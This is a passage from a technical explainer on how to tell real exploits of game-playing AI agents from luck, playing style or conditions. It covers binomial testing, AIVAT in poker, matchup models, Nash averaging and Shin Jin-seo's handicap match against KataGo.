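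The binomial test also assumes that games are independent. Some agents choose the same move whenever a position recurs, so an opponent can repeat a winning game exactly. Ten such wins prove that the agent has a weakness, but they provide hardly more information about other games than a single win. Results are also dependent, though less strongly, when a player's form or an agent's settings vary between sessions. If games come in sessions of ten and results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, 100 games provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36, independent games.

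Draws also make the binomial formula wrong, because a rating predicts a score, not a probability of winning. An expected score of 0.25 per game could mean that the opponent wins a quarter of the games and loses the rest, or draws half and never wins. Scores vary much less from game to game in the second case. A score of 5 points in ten games is 1.8 standard deviations above expectation in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A tester therefore needs to know the agent's usual draw rate, especially in chess, where fortresses can produce many draws.

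Selective publication can make lucky results look convincing. If the 1,000 ordinary players in the earlier example publish their results only if they win at least three of their ten games, readers will see about 12 records with an average win rate of 31%. No analysis of those 12 records alone can recover the true rate of 5%, because the information needed is in the other 988.

### Testing suspects on fresh games

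The most reliable protection against these errors is to choose suspects from one set of games and test them on another. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so ordinary players will win at about the baseline rate. The 12 lucky players will together win about six of their next 120 games.

Ten fresh games each would be enough to find a strong exploiter among the 12 players. An ordinary player has a 0.1% chance of winning four or more, so the chance that any of the 12 does so is about 1.2%. A player with a true win rate of 50% would get through the first round 95% of the time and then win at least four of the ten games 83% of the time. A player with a true win rate of 15% would get through the first round only 18% of the time, so testing with so few games would usually miss mild advantages.

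Before the second series, the tester should set the number of games, the agent's version and visits, and the treatment of draws. Combining the first series with the second would restore the selection effect. If an agent tends to repeat its moves, the new games should start from varied positions or use different random settings.

Programs trained as attackers also need a longer test, because training produces many versions and the best score in a short test is partly luck. Wang and colleagues tracked their attacker's progress with 50 games per version. They tested the strongest version on much larger samples, including 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, of which it won 1,007. The 95% interval for that win rate is about 94% to 97%, so luck in choosing the version could have had little effect on the result.

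### What an unbeaten record rules out

An agent that has never lost to an opponent may still lose to that opponent some of the time. If the opponent's true chance is *w*, the probability of no wins in *n* games is (1 − *w*)^*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, used this expression to work out what a small drug trial with no harmful events could rule out. Setting it equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *w*, with 95% confidence, of

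1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after 50 games without a loss, the opponent's true win rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 games without a loss.

After KataGo's developers had trained it on encirclement positions, Wang and colleagues' original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. The exact upper limit on the attacker's win rate from that result is 5.8%. Against the same network at fewer visits, the attacker won 119 of 2,050 games, which is also 5.8%, so the 50 games are only borderline evidence that the additional search helped.

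A longer record without a loss can be just as misleading about other opponents. Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. When they prevented KataGo from making such passes, that attacker lost all 1,600 games in one test, so its true win rate was almost certainly below 0.2%. They then trained a new attacker, which learned the encirclement plan and won all 1,048 games against the protected network playing without search. The earlier 1,600 games had provided almost no evidence about how the network would do against this new attacker.

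Results against many different opponents have a similar limitation. OpenAI Five was unbeaten in its first 400 Arena games, so by the rule of three its average loss rate was probably below about 0.75%. Its final loss rate of 0.6% was within that limit, even though one team beat it ten times. The limit applies only to the average over the kinds of opponents who turned up, and the best of them could win more often.

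The number of different opponents matters as well as the number of games. Suppose one player in 1,000 knows a plan that always works. If 1,000 randomly chosen people play one game each, there is a 37% chance that none of them knows it. If 100 people play ten games each, that chance rises to 90%, although the number of games is the same. Testers would need about 3,000 different people for a 95% chance of including at least one who knows the plan.

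Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. For a game-playing agent, a thorough search would involve opponents who deliberately try unusual plans. KataGo's years of ordinary use were not such a search. Missing reports weaken the evidence further. *Missing data as data* notes, for example, that finding no burglaries among 99% of a population is much more reassuring than finding none among 10%.

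### Removing luck from poker results

In poker, luck with the cards can hide even a large difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Claudico, a program that played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals in 2015. Claudico lost more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

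AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, reduces the effect of luck without requiring more hands. It starts with a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from each situation. It then makes three kinds of adjustment:

1. For each card dealt, it subtracts the estimated value after that card and adds the average value over all the cards that could have come. Suppose a helpful card has a probability of 1/4 and would make the agent's position worth 8 chips, while any other card would make it worth 0. The average is 2. If the helpful card comes, AIVAT takes 6 chips off the agent's result, and if it doesn't, AIVAT adds 2.
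2. It makes the same adjustment for the agent's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. This is possible because the testers know the probabilities in the agent's policy.
3. It averages the result over the private cards the agent might have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to play each of them the same way. The opponent could not see those cards and would have acted identically.

The adjustments average out to zero. In the example, AIVAT subtracts 6 chips a quarter of the time and adds 2 chips three-quarters of the time. The average is zero even if the value estimates are bad, so AIVAT doesn't favour either player in the long run. Bad estimates only make it less effective at removing luck.

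In a test on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the result per hand from 26.0 to 8.1 chips. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many. The reduction depends on how well the value function fits the opponent. In Leduc poker, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when a nearly perfect agent played a copy of itself, but by only 75% when it played an opponent who called or raised at random. The value function may also be a poor fit for an exploiter's play, in which case the test will need more hands.

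*DeepStack* (2017) describes how AIVAT changed the results of a match between the poker program DeepStack and 33 professionals. The table gives DeepStack's winnings in big blinds per hundred hands, with 95% intervals, against the three players who completed the requested 3,000 hands and finished ahead of the program, and against all 33 together.

| Opponent | Chips actually won by DeepStack | After AIVAT |
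|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | +7.0 ± 11.9 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −6.5 ± 64.8 | +12.6 ± 10.3 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | +41.1 ± 13.8 |
| All 33 professionals | +49.2 ± 22.0 | +48.6 ± 4.0 |

After the AIVAT adjustment, Sturc was probably losing slightly and the other two were clearly losing, although Sturc's unadjusted winnings suggested he had found a serious weakness. With AIVAT, DeepStack was significantly ahead of ten of the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands, compared with only four in the unadjusted results.

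Counting only the players who finished the match would also have introduced a selection effect, making the professionals look better than they were. The 11 who finished lost an average of 39 big blinds per hundred hands after adjustment, while the 22 who stopped early lost about 74 per hundred, weighted by the number of hands each played.

AIVAT can produce false results if the tester chooses the value function after seeing the games. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this with 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Pluribus had lost 7 big blinds per hundred hands in actual chips, but its developers' original AIVAT analysis put it ahead by 4.8. Kim and Sandholm do not dispute that analysis, but they deliberately tuned the value function to the recorded hands to show what could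 go wrong. One version made all 14 players big winners, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other versions made any chosen player appear to have won or to have lost, with p-values below 10^−60 either way. They conclude that testers must fix the value function before they see the data.

Kim and Sandholm also tried giving less weight to hands for which the value estimates were uncertain. They did not have Pluribus's move probabilities, so they could adjust only for the cards. Simply counting chips gave a standard error of 8.8 big blinds per hundred hands. The unweighted adjustment raised it to 9.9 because they had trained its value function on little data. Weighting reduced it to 7.5, which is equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands than the unweighted adjustment and about 27% fewer than counting chips. Weighting can also introduce a bias, which they estimated at 0.3 big blinds per hundred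 hands here.

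## Style and playing conditions

A residual that persists through hundreds of new games is almost certainly not luck, but style or playing conditions can cause it even when the agent makes no unusual mistakes.

### What style is and how to measure it

Style is a player's habitual choice of moves or plans, as distinct from overall strength. For testing purposes, two players differ in style if they score equally well against a broad range of opponents but regularly choose differently in similar positions. For example, one chess player might exchange queens in 70% of the positions where the exchange is reasonable, while another with the same rating does so in 20%.

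Such habits are consistent enough to identify people. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network on 63.7 million online chess games by 16,181 players. The network converts one player's moves in a game into a list of 512 numbers. Training makes lists from the same player more alike and lists from different players less alike, and the average of a player's lists serves as a profile of that player's style. To identify an unknown player, the researchers compared the profile from 100 of that player's games with every candidate's profile and picked the closest.

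Memorised openings would make it easy to identify a chess player from their moves, so the test used only the moves from move 15 onwards. The method still picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, compared with about 0.04% for random guessing. In a separate test limited to players rated close to 1900, it was right 92.6% of the time, so it was not relying only on differences in strength.

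The method did much worse on top players, identifying 31% of them from 2,157 candidates, but the network had trained on amateurs, so top players' styles may not be less distinctive. One person can also have more than one profile. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues separated the games a player opened as White with the king's pawn from those opened with the queen's pawn, the two profiles were on average as far apart as those of different people. A tester looking for opponents with similar styles should therefore compare games from the same openings.

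A profile shows that a player has recognisable habits, but only results against a particular agent can show whether those habits help against it.

### Equal ratings, different expected scores

A rating earned against people reflects how well a player's habits work against them, but those habits may work better or worse against a program with different strengths and weaknesses. In the invented example below, half of all games lead to sharp positions, where calculation decides the result, and half lead to quiet ones. Each player has a separate Elo strength for each kind of position.

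| Player | Strength in sharp positions | Strength in quiet positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2200 | 1800 |
| Ben | 1800 | 2200 |
| Typical human opponent | 2000 | 2000 |
| Agent | 2600 | 2200 |

Against typical human opponents, Ana scores 76% in sharp positions and 24% in quiet ones. Ben's scores are the reverse. Both average 50%, so both are rated 2000. Against the same opponents, the agent scores 97% in sharp positions and 76% in quiet ones. It averages 86%, so its rating is about 2322. The Elo formula therefore predicts that Ana and Ben will each score 13.5% against it.

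Ana is 400 points weaker than the agent in both kinds of position, so she scores 9%. Ben scores 1% in sharp positions but 50% in quiet ones, where he is as strong as the agent. His average is 25.5%, a residual of +0.12 per game, which would take roughly 60 games to detect. The residual would persist however many games they played, but the agent plays quiet positions exactly as well against Ben as against everyone else.

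People may also play differently against a program. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) observes that when a Go program starts a fight or leaves a group undefended, human opponents assume it has already calculated the answer, which affects their confidence and choice of strategy. A less intimidated player might do better than their rating against humans predicts, without knowing of any weakness in the program.

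### Estimating matchup effects

A single rating cannot represent Ben's advantage, because it gives him and Ana the same expected score. In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model, which gives each player two vectors, or lists of numbers. The blade represents attack and the chest represents defence. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) sets out two versions of the matchup score for player *a* against player *b*:

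inner-product version: *M*(*a*, *b*) = *a*_blade · *b*_chest − *b*_blade · *a*_chest

distance version: *M*(*a*, *b*) = |*b*_blade − *a*_chest|² − |*a*_blade − *b*_chest|²

The model converts this score into a probability:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*M*(*a*, *b*))).

Swapping the players changes the sign of *M*, so their probabilities always add up to 1. An analyst can also add the difference between the players' ordinary ratings to *M*. If the vectors then contribute nothing, the formula reduces to Elo on a different scale, where 400 Elo points correspond to 2.3 units of *M*.

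In the distance version, a player gains an advantage when their blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from their own chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Rock's blade is at the same point as Scissors' chest, Scissors' blade is at Paper's chest, and Paper's blade is at Rock's chest. If these three points form a triangle with sides of length 2, *M* for Rock against Scissors is 2² − 0² = 4, which gives Rock a 98% chance of winning. Scissors has the same chance against Paper, and Paper against Rock. A larger triangle brings all three probabilities closer to 100%.

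Chen and Joachims tested the model on online video games, sports, peer grading and elections, and found substantial matchup effects in several of these, especially online video games. The extra flexibility requires estimating many more values. With two-dimensional vectors and 1,958 players, the model has 7,828 independent values to estimate, compared with 1,957 for ratings alone.

In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) developed a more general model that limits the overall complexity of the matchup effects instead of fixing the length of the vectors. They compared it with a model that uses only ratings, on professional StarCraft II games from 2010 to 2016 and men's professional tennis matches from 2000 to 2018, keeping 30% of the results for testing.

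| Data | Players in the training data | Pairs who had met | Correct predictions, ratings alone | Correct predictions, matchup model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Men's tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% |

Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft II players can choose among many kinds of units, each suited to different opposition, while tennis players have fewer ways to change their game. They add that professional tennis players may have to be good at everything, because opponents soon find and attack any weakness. Matchup effects could be larger at lower levels, where a player may serve well but be weak from the back of the court.

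Part of the StarCraft II gain may come from changes in players' skill. Some players must have improved or declined over the six years, but the model doesn't account for when each game took place, and a flexible model can fit some of those changes as matchup effects. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat every large residual in StarCraft II as evidence of an exploit.

An analyst also cannot distinguish style from an exploit using a matchup model alone. If the data included Wang's trained attacker, the model would place the attacker's blade very close to KataGo's chest and predict the attacker's wins well. Other Go programs that lose to the encirclement plan would have chests in the same area. In the model, these results would look like an ordinary pattern of matchups, even though the games contain obvious blunders.

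### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of about 18 points, which he had chosen himself. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said humans could not beat AI in an even game but that three stones would give him the advantage.

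Shin had five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on a system with four graphics cards. According to Yangcheng Evening News, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. These limits probably did not make the program weak. Korea JoongAng Daily gives its reported capacity as 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If "variations" means visits, that is far more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans.

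Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners. Shin thought the move lost about a point, but Son quotes him as saying that it made his past month of preparation useless. At move 103 he tried to split two of KataGo's groups, and KataGo was estimated to be ahead for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves with nearly two hours left on his clock.

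Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, after a known 53-move sequence in the lower-right corner settled about a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo started the sequence, while IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says Shin steered the game into it. Both may be right, because IBTimes also reports that KataGo invaded the corner and Shin then chose a complex continuation over a simpler one. The sequence took about five minutes and left KataGo less room to create complications.

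Yangcheng Evening News identifies the sequence as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, in which some earlier Go programs made mistakes. KataGo did not make them this time, and the game remained difficult for Shin. He later cut through a large group in the centre, breaking his own rule against fighting, and his estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point. Shin said he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. His five-hour time allowance may therefore have affected the result as much as his opening did.

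The third game was much easier for Shin, who won by 11.5 points. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* reports that KataGo began with a move he knew from practice, but he deliberately left the familiar line and spent 2 minutes 25 seconds on his first reply. In Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, the commentator Park Jung-sang said Shin had knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to avoid complications.

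#### What could explain the result

The handicap is the most important condition, but it's hard to say what result it should have produced. Computer analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. That estimate applies only if both sides play at about the program's level, so it greatly overstates a person's chances. Shin put his own chances at about 10%. Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착”* reports that professionals had lost to KataGo even with three stones, and some with four. A complete record of other leading professionals' games against the same system at two stones would be a better baseline than any of these figures.

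Preparation probably also helped. The Korea Times reports that Shin spent months studying KataGo, while KataGo had no corresponding preparation for him. But this does not seem to have given him a reliable winning plan. He lost the first game after one unfamiliar move, and he won the third after leaving the line he had practised. According to IBTimes Australia, he said before the match that he had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones in practice.

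Shin's explanation was that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A professional giving a handicap might set a trap that fails against perfect play but works against a tired opponent. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as KataGo itself, so it normally rejects such traps. This could be a disadvantage in handicap games, although Shin said KataGo's aggressive play in the second game briefly made him think he would lose. KataGo has a setting that makes it play more aggressively in handicap games, as if its opponent searched less deeply. A rematch with that setting turned up would test Shin's explanation.

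Shin had also changed his style for the match. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that in a calm game, the low-error style of the former champion Lee Chang-ho had better prospects than the fighting style of Lee Sedol, who won one game against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Shin said protecting a lead would be unlikely to work in an even game, where he would have to return to his own fighting style. His approach against KataGo therefore depended on starting with an advantage.

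Chance could also explain the score. If a two-stone handicap made the players exactly equal, Shin would win at least two of three games half the time, and three games are far too few to estimate his true win rate. The moves are not clear evidence of an exploit either, because his two wins unfolded differently and no one has shown that he led KataGo into the same serious mistake in both.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap from its headline, and its opening sentence calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had already beaten KataGo repeatedly without a handicap, and had even given KataGo one. The Korea Times more narrowly calls Shin's win the first official series victory by a human under the competition's conditions. It also quotes Shin as saying he still could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo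 with two stones.

### Controls that separate style from an exploit

The most useful experiment varies the player and the plan separately. A tester first writes down the plan that game records suggest, then compares results in three ways.

| Comparison | Expected result if style is the cause | Expected result if an exploit is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other players of the same strength and style, without the plan | They share most of the residual | They score close to the rating's prediction |
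| The original player, without the plan | Most of the residual remains | Most of the residual disappears |
| Players with other styles, using the plan | They gain little | They gain a lot, even if they are weaker players |

In the invented example, suppose the plan steers 90% of games into quiet positions. Ben's score against the agent rises from 25% to 45%, but Ana's stays at 9% because she is as far behind the agent in quiet positions as in sharp ones. The plan mainly rewards Ben's existing skill. By contrast, players who would normally have almost no chance against KataGo can win with the encirclement plan.

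Profiles like those of McIlroy-Young and colleagues could help find players with similar styles, but their low accuracy for top players makes such matches less reliable at professional level. A player who knows the plan may use parts of it without meaning to, even in games meant to be played without it. Games from before the player learned the plan would avoid this problem, provided the player has not improved much since. Otherwise, the tester can assign games with and without the plan in random order, so that learning and tiredness affect both about equally. Detecting a rise from 25% to 45% takes about 70 games of each kind, but a strong exploit would show up much sooner.

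The tester must also keep the conditions the same in every comparison:

- **Colours:** each player should have each colour equally often, because moving first affects the chances. In handicap games, the player receiving the stones should be the same throughout.
- **Time limits:** both sides need the same limits as in the original games. The agent also needs the same hardware and visits.
- **Handicap:** the number of stones and any compensation points should stay fixed.
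- **Software version:** the tester should record the exact network and settings, including any special setting for handicap games.

Once the result is repeatable under fixed conditions, the tester can change one condition at a time. For Shin's match, the tester could usefully keep the two-stone handicap and the same KataGo system but ask Shin to return to his fighting style. Another professional could then try Shin's low-risk approach. If both players succeeded with that approach at two stones but failed in even games, the advantage would depend on the handicap. If their two-stone results improved sharply when KataGo had less time, its limited search would be part of the explanation.

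### When a style weakness becomes an exploit

Some weaknesses are tied to a style of play but are large enough for almost anyone to exploit. Suppose the agent still plays at a 2600 level in sharp positions but gets worse in quiet ones, and a typical player rated 2000, with no special talent for quiet positions, steers 90% of games into them.

| Agent's strength in quiet positions | Typical player's score against the agent |
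|---|---|
| 2200 | 22% |
| 1800 | 69% |
| 1400 | 88% |

If the agent plays quiet positions at a 2200 level, it still wins most games, and steering toward those positions is little more than a sensible choice of style. If its level there is 1400, a player far below its overall rating can beat it at will, and it makes errors that it would not make against equally strong opponents in other positions. This is an exploit in practice, even if the agent plays every quiet position equally badly and the opponent never sets a trap.

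Where a case falls depends mostly on how often an opponent can force the kind of position where the agent is weak, and on how strong the opponent must be to win from there. Closed positions against older chess engines were a borderline case, because experts could often reach them but still needed considerable skill to win. The encirclement plan is clearly an exploit by both measures. A tendency to play too safely when behind is harder to exploit, because the opponent must first get ahead.

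## Tables of who beats whom

One opponent's record against an agent doesn't show which of the two is unusual, but a table of results between every pair of players often can. If an opponent does better than its rating predicts against everybody, its rating is too low. If several opponents do unexpectedly well against the same agent, they may share a style or a plan. If only one pair's result is unexpected, the cause is probably specific to that pair.

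Researchers call a table of who beats whom a payoff matrix. The entry *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that player *i* beats player *j*, so *p*(*i*, *j*) and *p*(*j*, *i*) sum to 1. In practice, each entry is an observed win rate with its own sampling error.

### Separating ratings from cycles

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split a payoff matrix into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. They first convert each win rate to log-odds:

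*a*(*i*, *j*) = ln[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (1 − *p*(*i*, *j*))].

An even match gives 0, and swapping the players changes the sign. On this scale the Elo formula is a simple subtraction, and one unit equals about 174 Elo points. Each player's rating *r* is the average of that player's row, counting 0 for the player against itself. Whatever the ratings leave over is the cyclic part:

cyclic part = *a*(*i*, *j*) − (*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)).

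Ratings fit the whole table exactly only if the log-odds around every loop of three players add up to zero.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fails this test. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. The row averages are 0.80 for A, −0.04 for B and −0.76 for C.

| Pair | Actual log-odds | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
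|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.64 | 55% | 70% |
| B against C | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.64 | 52% | 67% |
| A against C | 2.20 | 1.56 | +0.64 | 90% | 83% |

The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.20 + 0.08 − 2.20 = −1.92. The split divides this error equally among the three pairs, so each is off by 0.64. Ordinary Elo ratings differ slightly because they match each player's total predicted score to the actual total. They predict that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 64% and A beats C 78%, each about 12 percentage points off.

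These results contain no cycle, because A beats B and both beat C. Even so, a tester who looked only at B's games against A would see B scoring 45% instead of the predicted 33%, and might suspect that B had found a weakness. The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because a large value doesn't prove that a cycle exists.

### Transitive results that ratings cannot fit

Bertrand and colleagues call results additive if the log-odds add up in the way Elo requires. All additive results are transitive, but transitive results need not be additive. Their alternative gives each player a strength *s* and a consistency *v*. When every consistency is positive, the predicted win rate is

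P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*(*i*) × *v*(*j*) × (*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)))).

In this version the stronger player is always the favourite, so cycles can't occur. A player with low consistency gets results close to even against everybody, so it loses to weak players and beats strong ones more often than expected.

This model fits the example exactly, with strengths of 2.20, 0.63 and 0 for A, B and C. A and C both have a consistency of 1, but B's is only 0.13. B may play risky games that are close to a coin toss against any opponent, in which case B's good results against A are no evidence of a weakness in A. The table supports this explanation, because a risky player should do worse than expected against weaker opponents, and B scores 52% against C where Elo predicts 64%. A player who had found an exploit in A would have no reason to underperform against C.

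Bertrand and colleagues prove that any payoff matrix can be written as a sum of terms of this kind, if some consistencies may be negative, and that at most one of the terms is transitive. They examined the largest term in two sets of human results. It was fully transitive in 4.7 million games among more than 40,000 strong players on Lichess, an online chess site, when measured among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. It was less transitive in 1.7 million games of StarCraft II among 20,000 tournament players, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The smaller terms can still contain cycles, so the chess result doesn't rule out that a few players have a plan that works against one opponent.

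### Adding a cyclic term to Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed multidimensional Elo, which can predict cycles. In its simplest form, each player has a rating *r* and two further numbers, *x* and *y*:

*a*(*i*, *j*) = *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) + *x*(*i*)*y*(*j*) − *y*(*i*)*x*(*j*).

The last two terms serve the same purpose as the matchup score in the blade-chest model. If *x* and *y* are a player's coordinates on a map, the player has an advantage over opponents up to half a turn anticlockwise around the centre and a disadvantage against those on the other side. Rock, scissors and paper fit this pattern when spaced equally around a circle, anticlockwise in that order. More pairs of numbers allow more complicated cycles.

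They tried the model on results among seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen, a commercial Go program. Karl Tuyls and colleagues had already noticed a cycle among three of these programs. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
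| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, while multidimensional Elo gets all three right. Multidimensional Elo's close fit is not surprising, because it has 24 numbers to fit 28 pairings. On simulated and computer-played games with a fifth of the results hidden, Bertrand and colleagues' model predicted the missing results better on average with fewer numbers per player.

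The least certain result in the cycle is Zen's 60% win rate against the value version, which takes about 150 games to distinguish from an even match. Even if Zen and the value version were equal, the results would be far from additive, because the policy version beat Zen every time but lost most of its games against the value version.

### Near-copies and missing pairings

Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool, so they can shift even when no player changes. If the pool in Lanctot and colleagues' example contains ten copies of B, Elo's prediction for A against C falls from 78% to about 63%, although A still wins 90% of those games. The residual for that pair grows from 0.12 to 0.27. The prediction for A against B falls to 58%, close to the true 55%, so the residual that made B look suspicious almost disappears.

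This matters for finding exploits because training produces many saved versions of the same program. In the invented example below, an agent beats an amateur in 99% of games, the amateur beats an attacker in 90%, and the attacker beats the agent in 95%. All pairs play equally often.

| Pair | Residual with one attacker | Residual with ten copies of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker against agent | +0.45 | +0.10 |
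| Amateur against attacker | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| Agent against amateur | +0.45 | +0.95 |

With ten copies of the attacker in the pool, the agent loses so often that its rating falls sharply. Elo then predicts that it will score only 15% against the attacker, so its actual score of 5% is no longer very surprising. The largest residual in the table now comes from the agent's win over the amateur, and a tester who ranked the residuals by size would examine that pair first instead of the agent and the attacker.

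Missing pairings can distort ratings just as badly. Hamilton and colleagues prove this using pools whose pairings form a chain, where the rating difference between two players is the sum of the log-odds along the chain. Suppose A and C in the earlier example both play B but never meet each other. Their ratings then differ by only 0.28, or 49 Elo points, and the predicted win rate for A against C is 57%. If instead A and B both play C but never meet each other, the predicted win rate for A against B is 89%, far above the true 55%.

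A round-robin, in which every pair plays equally often, leaves no pairings missing, but it doesn't correct for copies of the same program. To do that, the tester has to keep only one version of each program or use a rating method that discounts near-duplicates.

### Ratings that discount copies

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution is Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two people each choose an agent from the table, possibly at random, and each person's winnings are the log-odds that their agent beats the other's. The Nash equilibrium of this game gives a weight to every agent. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against the weighted mix of agents.

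Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. All three have a weight of one third and a rating of 0. If someone adds an exact copy of C, C and its copy each get a weight of one sixth, and every rating stays at 0. Plain averages would put B at 1.15 and A at −1.15, because B's wins against C and A's losses to C now count twice.

Nash averaging handles copies well, but it can penalize an agent heavily for a single weakness. In the invented example with one attacker, the weights are 23% for the agent, 30% for the amateur and 47% for the attacker, and all three have the same rating. Adding copies of the attacker doesn't change this. The tie correctly reflects the cycle, but it would be a poor guide for choosing a strong training partner. Lanctot and colleagues also object that the method is very sensitive to which agents are included, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that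 a tiny change in the results can shift the weights sharply.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task or game as a vote on which agent is better. One voting method, maximal lotteries, finds an equilibrium as Nash averaging does, but uses the margin of votes for one agent over another. It therefore needs only a record of which agent did better each time, not scores on a common scale. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation gives ranked groups, and agents that beat each other in a cycle share a group. Unlike multidimensional Elo, the method resists distortion from added copies of an agent.

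In 2025, Luke Marris and colleagues introduced deviation ratings, which extend protection against copies to games with more than two players and games that are not zero-sum. They tested the method on evaluations of language models, among other data. Elo is still common, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes its use in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models. Copies are also likely to distort ratings when language models play games against each other, because developers often enter several versions of one model.

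In a search for exploits, a copy-resistant rating is most useful as a check on Elo residuals, the differences between actual results and those Elo predicts. If a large residual depends on how many versions of one program are in the pool, it is weak evidence about the agent. The direct win rate between two players doesn't change with the pool, so researchers should always report it alongside the rating.

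### The spinning-top claim

If cycles were rare among very strong players, a high rating would be some protection against exploits. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games people enjoy have this property. The paper represents all the strategies for a game as a spinning top, with height showing strength and width showing the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles, and narrow again towards perfect play.

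Part of the argument is a proof that very long cycles exist. Suppose two Go players each fill one half of the board, leaving only the central point empty. The order in which a player places about 180 stones can encode an identification number of roughly 1,000 bits. Each player reads the other's number, looks up the pair in a prearranged table, and resigns if the table lists them as the loser. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play this way, and such strategies would be weak against ordinary opponents. The proof shows that there are enormously many cycles, but not that they become rarer with skill.

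Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games. Eight were small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game, they created 2,000 search programs that differed in search depth, number of simulated games and random seed. Some were designed to lose. After they removed programs with identical results, an average of about 1,000 remained per game. Each pair played twice, with each program moving first once. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used results from matches among 900 agents in AlphaStar's training league.

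To measure cycling, they found the equilibrium mix of agents in the table, put every agent in that mix into one cluster, removed those agents, and repeated the process with the rest. If there are no cycles or ties, each cluster contains a single agent. Rock, paper and scissors would all fall into one cluster because they form a cycle. In all nine games, the clusters were largest among agents of middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest.

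This evidence for the claim is weaker than it appears. On a tiny board, a deep enough search plays perfectly, and neither of two perfect players can win a pair of games in which they swap who moves first, so cycles must disappear among the strongest players. Programs for full-sized Go are far from perfect, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the shape for StarCraft II partly reflects how AlphaStar was trained. Each new agent learned to beat its predecessors, so the earliest agents lost to nearly all the others.

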